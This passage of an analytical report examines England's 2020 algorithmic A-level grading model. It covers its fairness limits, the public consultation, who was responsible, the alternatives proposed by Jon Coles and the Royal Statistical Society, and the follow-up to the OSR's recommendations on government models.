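The benchmark was also limited. Ofqual wrote that standardisation was not meant to reduce existing inequalities, only to avoid adding to them or narrowing them artificially. This aim is defensible for an exam regulator, whose job is to report what students can do. But the 2020 model reproduced the attainment gap partly through the results of earlier students at the same school, whereas exams reproduce it through each student's own answers. The OSR noted that public discussion of these historical patterns had been limited before the results came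 out.

The exception for small entries created a different kind of inequality, because teachers' grades tended to be generous and counted most in small classes. Two equally able students with equally generous teachers could therefore get different grades if one was in a class of three and the other in a class of 50. Centres that taught in small groups stood to gain, which would tend to favour independent schools over large sixth-form colleges.

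Ofqual's early equality analysis could not have revealed this, because it used predictions from the testing stage, which did not yet include the exception, and did not examine type of school. Ofqual's later analysis of the 2020 grades covered the finished model, but a finding of no bias between groups of students does not rule out an advantage for particular types of centre.

The OSR wrote that "a perception" that students from lower socio-economic groups had been disadvantaged was a key cause of public dissatisfaction when results came out. "Perception" is consistent with the evidence on average gaps, but it is less accurate for a very able student at a school with no recent A* grades, whose chance of getting one really was lower because of where they studied. Many people who said the system was unfair to poorer students may have had such a student in mind, and the analysis of average gaps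 did not address their complaint.

### Public acceptance

Ofqual opened a public consultation on its plans on 15 April 2020 and received more than 12,500 responses. Oldroyd reports that 89% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the aims of statistical standardisation. The figure was only 45% among groups representing teachers, including unions.

The 89% shows less support than it appears to. People chose whether to respond, so they were not a representative sample of students and parents. They were also judging aims that are hard to oppose. Those listed in Ofqual's technical report include giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved and protecting them from systematic disadvantage. Nobody yet knew the final method or had seen a grade. A student could sincerely support consistent standards in April and be outraged in August at losing a university place because of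 them. The lower figure for teachers' groups was perhaps the more useful warning, since their members would have to explain the results to students.

The OSR found that the regulators had engaged with the public on a large scale, but where they had tested acceptability, they had mainly tested the process of calculating grades and not its effect on individuals. Some countries had done little testing of any kind. The OSR suggested that, as a result, the regulators may not have fully appreciated the risk of public concern. In Scotland, the independent review criticised a lack of early transparency, which would also have made it harder for people to judge what the process might mean for them.

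A more demanding test would have been to ask parents to imagine that their child's teachers had judged her a B student, but that she had received a D because of her school's past results. Ofqual was familiar with this kind of research. In March, while exams were still possible, its staff had discussed testing whether parents would send "their children to empty schools to do exams".

Evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025 makes the OSR's suggestion harder to accept for England. Ofqual's statement describes a paper from March 2020 on how moderated teacher estimates might work. It proposed collecting grades and rank orders and adjusting them statistically, much as Ofqual went on to do. It also set out what could go wrong:

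- Some students would always do much better or worse than their centre expected, and moderation could not account for this, so some were likely to be "unfairly disadvantaged".
- The method would be difficult to explain, which might undermine public confidence.
- Some groups might fare worse than others, such as students at state schools compared with those at independent schools.
- Ofqual might appear to have ignored teachers' views and "downgraded" students because of earlier scores and the previous year's results, which "might be difficult to defend publicly".
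- Students would have "no obvious mechanism to appeal".

These are close to the main complaints of August.

The paper almost certainly came from Ofqual. On 17 March, the day before the government cancelled exams, Cath Jadhav, Ofqual's director of standards and comparability, emailed the DfE a document called "Moderated teacher estimates". The DfE had asked for more detail on how the approach would work and what the risks were, and the paper covers both. Two days later, the DfE sent Downing Street a proposal that described rank orders in nearly the same words and attributed the approach to Ofqual. Jadhav may have written the paper herself, but the evidence shows only that she sent what appears to be the same document. Ofqual had sent the DfE a separate paper, "Contingency planning options and risks", on 16 March, which compared ways of running or replacing the exams.

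The DfE had also warned Williamson on 16 March that moderation would probably lower teachers' predictions overall and might lead to "a high level of challenge". Oldroyd says officials and ministers recognised from the start that a standardisation model could never be completely fair to everyone.

The OSR was writing about four countries and relied on meetings and public documents, so it may never have seen the March paper. For England, at least, lack of foresight is not a sufficient explanation, because Ofqual had identified the risk. But Ofqual had not measured it, and did not find out before August how many students would be affected or how angry they would be. The good results for accuracy and group fairness may also have made the earlier worries seem less pressing, although neither test addressed them.

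Ofqual had suggested an alternative in which schools would issue a leaving certificate with teachers' estimated grades and a short commentary, without statistical adjustment. In comments to the DfE on 16 March, Ofqual said that this might "command more public confidence and be less open to challenge" than moderated estimates. The DfE's first draft of its advice to Williamson included leaving certificates among six options, but they were not among the three main options in the final version.

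## Who was responsible, and what government was told to change

By the end of March 2020, Ofqual and the Department for Education (DfE) knew the main risks of adjusting teachers' grades. Who was responsible for going ahead depends partly on who had the power to choose another approach.

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) distinguishes between a model's commissioner, typically a minister, who decides what the model is for, and its developer, typically a team of officials. The OSR's first lesson for commissioners was that a model might not be the best way to meet their need. Even a model that is "right" may produce results the public will not accept, so commissioners should consider acceptability as well as accuracy and stay open to alternatives. They should also understand the model's assumptions, advise on which are acceptable, and regularly review whether the model will meet the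 policy aim.

### The minister's direction

In England the commissioner was Gavin Williamson. Ofqual is independent of ministers and answers to Parliament, but the Education Secretary can publish a direction on government policy, which Ofqual must take into account. Ministers rarely use this power. According to Oldroyd, Williamson's direction of 31 March 2020 asked Ofqual for six things:

- a replacement for the summer exams, developed with the exam boards, so that students could move on to further study or work
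- calculated grades based on centres' judgements, supplemented by other evidence
- standardisation across schools and colleges
- qualification standards maintained as far as possible, with a spread of grades similar to previous years
- an appeals process confined to errors of data and procedure
- exams, as soon as reasonably possible, for students who thought their grade did not reflect their ability.

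Basing grades on centres' judgements conflicted with keeping the usual spread of grades, because teachers' grades were much higher than earlier results. Williamson had told Ofqual to keep the usual spread "as far as is possible", and Ofqual chose how to do so. The wording allowed some departure from that spread, but Ofqual made little use of it. Its decision document of 22 May said the model would give a centre's past results more weight than the grades the centre submitted, where that made accurate grades more likely. For larger entries, the final model gave the submitted grades no weight and kept only the centre's rankings.

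Ofqual had also helped shape the commission. The paper the DfE sent to Downing Street on 19 March set out Ofqual's proposed approach, and the Prime Minister agreed to it that night. On 25 March, officials told Williamson that he would need to issue a direction. Ofqual's chief regulator had advised them that calculated grades and autumn exams would mean departing from Ofqual's rules and would "cut across their statutory objectives". The direction therefore gave Ofqual formal backing for a plan that was largely its own. This differs from the OSR's account, in which a minister states a need and a developer then works out how to meet it.

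The government made the bigger decision, to cancel exams, but the DfE has found no document showing exactly how. Oldroyd places the decision between 11.48am and about 2.35pm on 18 March and says that, as far as the DfE knows, it did not follow from advice by the department's own officials. A meeting of ministers had ruled out postponing the exams on 17 March, so the main alternatives to a grading model were gone before anyone commissioned one.

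### What the department controlled

The DfE stressed the limits of its power. It said Ofqual shared drafts of its publications, often at short notice, and considered the department's comments, but ministers did not formally approve the documents or have the final say. The department also said it left Ofqual to consult teachers' representatives to protect the regulator's credibility.

Ministers were still closely informed. Nick Gibb, the schools minister, met Ofqual every week, and DfE officials attended the weekly board that Ofqual ran with the exam boards. This was roughly the regular review that the OSR later recommended, so more meetings would probably not have helped. The department's weakness was that it had little expertise of its own to question what it heard. It took reassurance from Ofqual's panel of experts, which the Royal Statistical Society thought had too few outsiders. Williamson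 told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that all his professional advice on qualifications "sat within Ofqual", so in practice he relied on the model's designers to tell him whether it was any good.

He also said that scrapping the system was not entirely his decision, and that the chief regulator and the whole Ofqual board would have resigned if he had tried to. He had a point about the law, since Ofqual had to consider his directions but not necessarily follow them. But he could have issued a new direction relaxing the requirement for a normal spread of grades, and he used the same power several times during the pandemic. His claim about resignations cannot be tested. The board did not resign as a group when Ofqual accepted teacher grades on 17 August, but by then the protests had left it with little choice.

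Camden (2021), in *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*, recalls that ministers were widely reported to have tried to blame Ofqual. Its chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned soon after the reversal, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". The phrase is misleading because the model had kept national results close to earlier years' results, as directed. The DfE's top official, Jonathan Slater, also left, while Williamson stayed in post until September 2021.

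### Jon Coles's warning

The Inquiry's first two reports dealt with other subjects, and its evidence on exams comes from witnesses, several of whom were defending their own decisions. Jon Coles, who had less to defend, runs United Learning, a trust that had about 87 schools in 2020. He had previously been a senior DfE official, and his team there set up Ofqual.

Coles told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he began raising concerns in March 2020, before Ofqual had published any proposals. He accepted that grades needed some moderation, but he wanted it to be lenient. When schools closed, students still had two months to work hard or slack off, and nobody could know which questions they would have faced. A teacher could reasonably think that a student might get either of two grades. Coles argued that always using national totals to settle that doubt would be unfair to individuals.

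Coles wrote to Williamson on 10 July, in a letter that the Inquiry released as *Letter from Jon Coles (United Learning)* (2025). He objected that the model would discard teacher grades for all large entries. Ofqual was keeping teacher grades for small classes because statistics were unreliable there, but Coles said statistics would not be valid for most large classes either, because schools' results vary too much from year to year.

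Coles and Williamson met within days and disagree about what was said. According to Schools Week's *'It's too late to do anything'*, Coles testified that Williamson thought he might be right but said it was "too late to do anything about it". Williamson told the Inquiry he did not recall saying so. His special adviser summarised the meeting differently in an email, writing that there was no obvious route that avoided every problem, that there would probably be winners and losers, and that Williamson wanted a system "as fair as possible, arising from a less than perfect situation". The email does not show whether Williamson used the words Coles attributed to him, but it suggests that he understood the objection and decided to carry on.

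Williamson asked Coles to speak to Gibb and to his policy adviser so that they could challenge Ofqual, and says that Ofqual kept insisting its system was the best available. He called Coles the first person to tell him something was wrong. His own officials had warned him in March that moderation might provoke a strong public reaction, but that warning was not about the model's design.

With about a month left before A-level results, there was probably too little time to design, test and explain a new model, but enough to use teacher grades instead. In August, Ofqual and the exam boards switched GCSE results to teacher grades in three days.

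### "Groupthink" and the case against any adjustment

Williamson blamed "too much of a collective groupthink" across all four countries. In his view, people trust the teacher who knows the child, so any system that let someone else change the teacher's grade would have seemed unjust. He thought even Coles's version would have failed.

"Groupthink" describes the agreement on the principle of standardisation better than it describes views of Ofqual's model. Almost everyone involved wanted some adjustment, including Coles and the Society, but both had criticised Ofqual's planned method. Williamson also said that the leaders of every teaching union would have told him that moderation was necessary. That is hard to reconcile with Ofqual's consultation, in which fewer than half of teachers' groups and unions supported its aims.

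Heather Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, asked why officials had worried so much about grade inflation in an emergency. Williamson replied that Ofqual was set up to be "obsessed" with it. When the Inquiry's lawyer suggested that he had been pushing for moderation too, he answered that unions, head teachers and the Labour Party had all wanted it. In his direction, he had asked for a normal spread of grades.

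Susan Acland-Hood, who succeeded Slater as the DfE's permanent secretary, gave a more careful version of the same argument to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). She arrived in September 2020 and based her evidence on documents and the department's review of what went wrong. She said of a milder form of standardisation, "I am not at all convinced that it would have stood." Students could not see how an adjusted grade related to their own work, and they knew that a teacher had judged them differently. She did not accept that Ofqual had put statistics before fairness, because students in different years also deserve to be treated alike.

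Her conclusion is close to what Roger Taylor of Ofqual told MPs in 2020. It is plausible, but it also suits both organisations, because the choice of model matters less if every form of standardisation was bound to fail. The failures in the four countries do not prove it, because all four let teachers submit grades and then allowed a statistical process to overrule them. None tested a system in which statistics guided teachers before they submitted grades.

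Acland-Hood said that with hindsight she would have tried giving each school a reasonable range of grades based on statistics, then asking teachers to make their judgements knowing that results outside the range would prompt questions. She expected that this would have led to significant grade inflation, and thought some schools would have stretched their range more than others. The DfE now requires schools to keep a sample of students' work each year so that, in a future emergency, grades and any changes to them can be based on that work.

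### The Society's alternative

The Royal Statistical Society had proposed something similar in its response to the OSR's review, *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* (2021), which describes two ways to use a model. Ofqual adjusted individuals' grades, which limits grade inflation but overrules many teachers. The alternative was to identify schools with unusual grades and ask how they had arrived at them, which would change fewer individual grades but allow more inflation. The Society complained that there had been no open public discussion of the choice.

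The Society did not give a formula, but a simple test shows how the idea might work:

**z = (T − nP) / √[nP(1 − P)]**

T is the number of students teachers placed at a given grade or better, n is the number of students entered, and P is the predicted proportion at that grade or better. z measures how far the teachers' total exceeds the prediction, relative to the variation expected by chance if students' results were independent. An exam board might query any centre with a z above 2.

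In the invented class of 20 described earlier, teachers put 15 students at grade C or better, and the model predicted 13.1. That gives a z of 0.9, so the board would accept all the grades, including the seven that Ofqual's model lowered. If a college ten times the size had submitted the same proportions, z would be just over 2.8 and the board would ask for an explanation. The college could point to an unusually strong year or a new teacher, which it had no way to do under Ofqual's model.

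The main weakness is that mild generosity would go unnoticed even if it were widespread. If every class of 20 in the country were graded as generously as the one in this example, the national share of grades at C or better would rise from about 65% to 75% without triggering any queries. Boards could combine results across subjects to catch a school that graded generously in all of them, but they would still miss a small rise at every school. Schools that had graded strictly would lose out, and so would students from other years who competed with the class of 2020 for jobs.

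Ofqual found that the submitted grades were higher than expected overall, and that some centres with a normal spread of past results had submitted only A* and A grades. Querying grades would easily have identified those centres, but it would have taken time, and there were only two months between submission and results. Someone would also have had to decide what to do when a school stood by its grades. The Society acknowledged the time pressure but believed the method could have been legal and fair.

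The Society's alternative controls grade inflation much less than Ofqual's model does on paper, but it looks much better than what students eventually received. The final grades included all of the inflation in teachers' grades and had no check on the most generous centres. Even a light system of queries would have improved on that, if the public had accepted it. Students at the queried schools might well have protested, but there would have been far fewer of them, and their schools would have had a chance to answer first.

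### The five recommendations

The OSR made five recommendations, aimed mainly at the centre of government:

1. The heads of the Analysis Function and the Digital Function, the civil service's networks for analysts and digital staff, should provide joined-up leadership on models.
2. Those networks should create a comprehensive directory of guidance, supported by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body.
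3. The same bodies should develop guidance on testing whether the public will accept a model.
4. Commissioners and developers should have clear roles and communicate clearly, in line with the Aqua Book, the government's guide to good analysis.
5. Any government body developing an advanced model with high public value should consult the National Statistician.

The fourth recommendation largely restated existing policy. Officials had worried about the quality of government models since at least 2012, when the heads of the civil service commissioned the *Review of quality assurance*, which found hundreds of models influencing policy. Written guidance on roles was available before 2020, but responsibilities were still unclear in England, where an independent regulator with its own legal duties developed the model.

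The fifth would have brought in the outside statistical challenge that Ofqual's model lacked. The National Statistician leads the Office for National Statistics, which belongs to the same parent authority as the OSR, so the OSR was in effect recommending a sister organisation. The advice could still be sound, but a public body might reasonably also want a reviewer from outside government.

The clearest follow-up came from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) itself, which had promised guidance. It published a first version in October 2021 and the final version, *Guidance for Models*, in 2022. The final version credits both the exam review and a later case study of QCovid, a model that estimates a person's risk of serious illness from COVID-19. A staff post, *A model's journey to Trustworthiness, Quality and Value*, says the guidance incorporates all the lessons from both. It also explains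 that the OSR loosened the link to the Code of Practice for Statistics because analysts and data scientists thought the messages were stronger without it.

The guidance from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) covers machine learning as well as traditional statistics, wherever the results inform decisions or policy. Its opening part, *Planning a model that serves the public good*, advises developers to consider whether their approach suits its intended use before they build anything, which is also the lesson for commissioners. The guidance consists of principles and checklists and refers readers elsewhere for technical help. It adds that regulating these areas properly requires agreement across several sectors, and that work on this was still in progress. In 2020 the OSR had said that it did not regulate the operational use of models, and the guidance did not give it power to do so.

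It is harder to tell how far government acted on the other recommendations, partly because the OSR's summary contains no deadlines or requests to report back. The list of organisations in the OSR's own guidance is a small step towards the directory. In November 2021 the government also published a standard for public bodies to record how they use algorithms, and in 2024 it announced that all departments would have to follow it. The standard is close to what the OSR wanted on transparency, but there is little reason to credit the review with it, because the CDEI had already called for mandatory disclosure in November 2020, four months before the review came out. The exam protests may have strengthened the case for the standard.

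### Did public bodies turn away from models?

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) feared that public bodies would now avoid models, mainly because Williamson had promised in January 2021 to trust teachers instead of algorithms. The OSR quotes Ed Humpherson as saying that public debate about models "veers between blind optimism in their potential and complete rejection".

The Society thought the 2021 plans went too far in avoiding algorithms after 2020. Its vice-president, Sharon Witherspoon, said that ruling them out "risks missing the point", because the question was whether an algorithm suited its purpose. The plans made only vague references to using statistics for quality control, and the Society feared a "laissez-faire attitude in school processes". It accepted that teacher grades might be inevitable by then, but urged exam boards to check grades against schools' past results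 before publishing them. This adapted the Society's 2020 alternative to a year in which teachers would set the grades.

Williamson's promise is weak evidence of a wider retreat from algorithms. He was the minister most damaged by the previous model, and he was talking about the same exams only five months later. Most ministers in his position would have avoided a repeat, whatever they thought of statistics. A month after his promise, in February 2021, health officials in England used QCovid to identify more people who should shield from the virus and be vaccinated sooner. QCovid also affected individuals directly, but it mostly offered them extra protection, while the exam models lowered some students' grades. The public may object less to algorithms than to losing something because of one.

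Statistical prediction soon returned to exam grading. ADR UK's *Evaluation of centre assessment grades and grading gaps in summer 2020* says that research on the 2020 grades supported the use of teacher judgement in 2021 and the return to exams in 2022. According to Ofqual, in a normal exam year exam boards use students' GCSE results to predict how the national A-level cohort will perform, and consider those predictions when setting grade boundaries. If results differ too much from the predictions, the boards have to give Ofqual evidence to justify the difference. Each student's grade still depends on the marks they earn.
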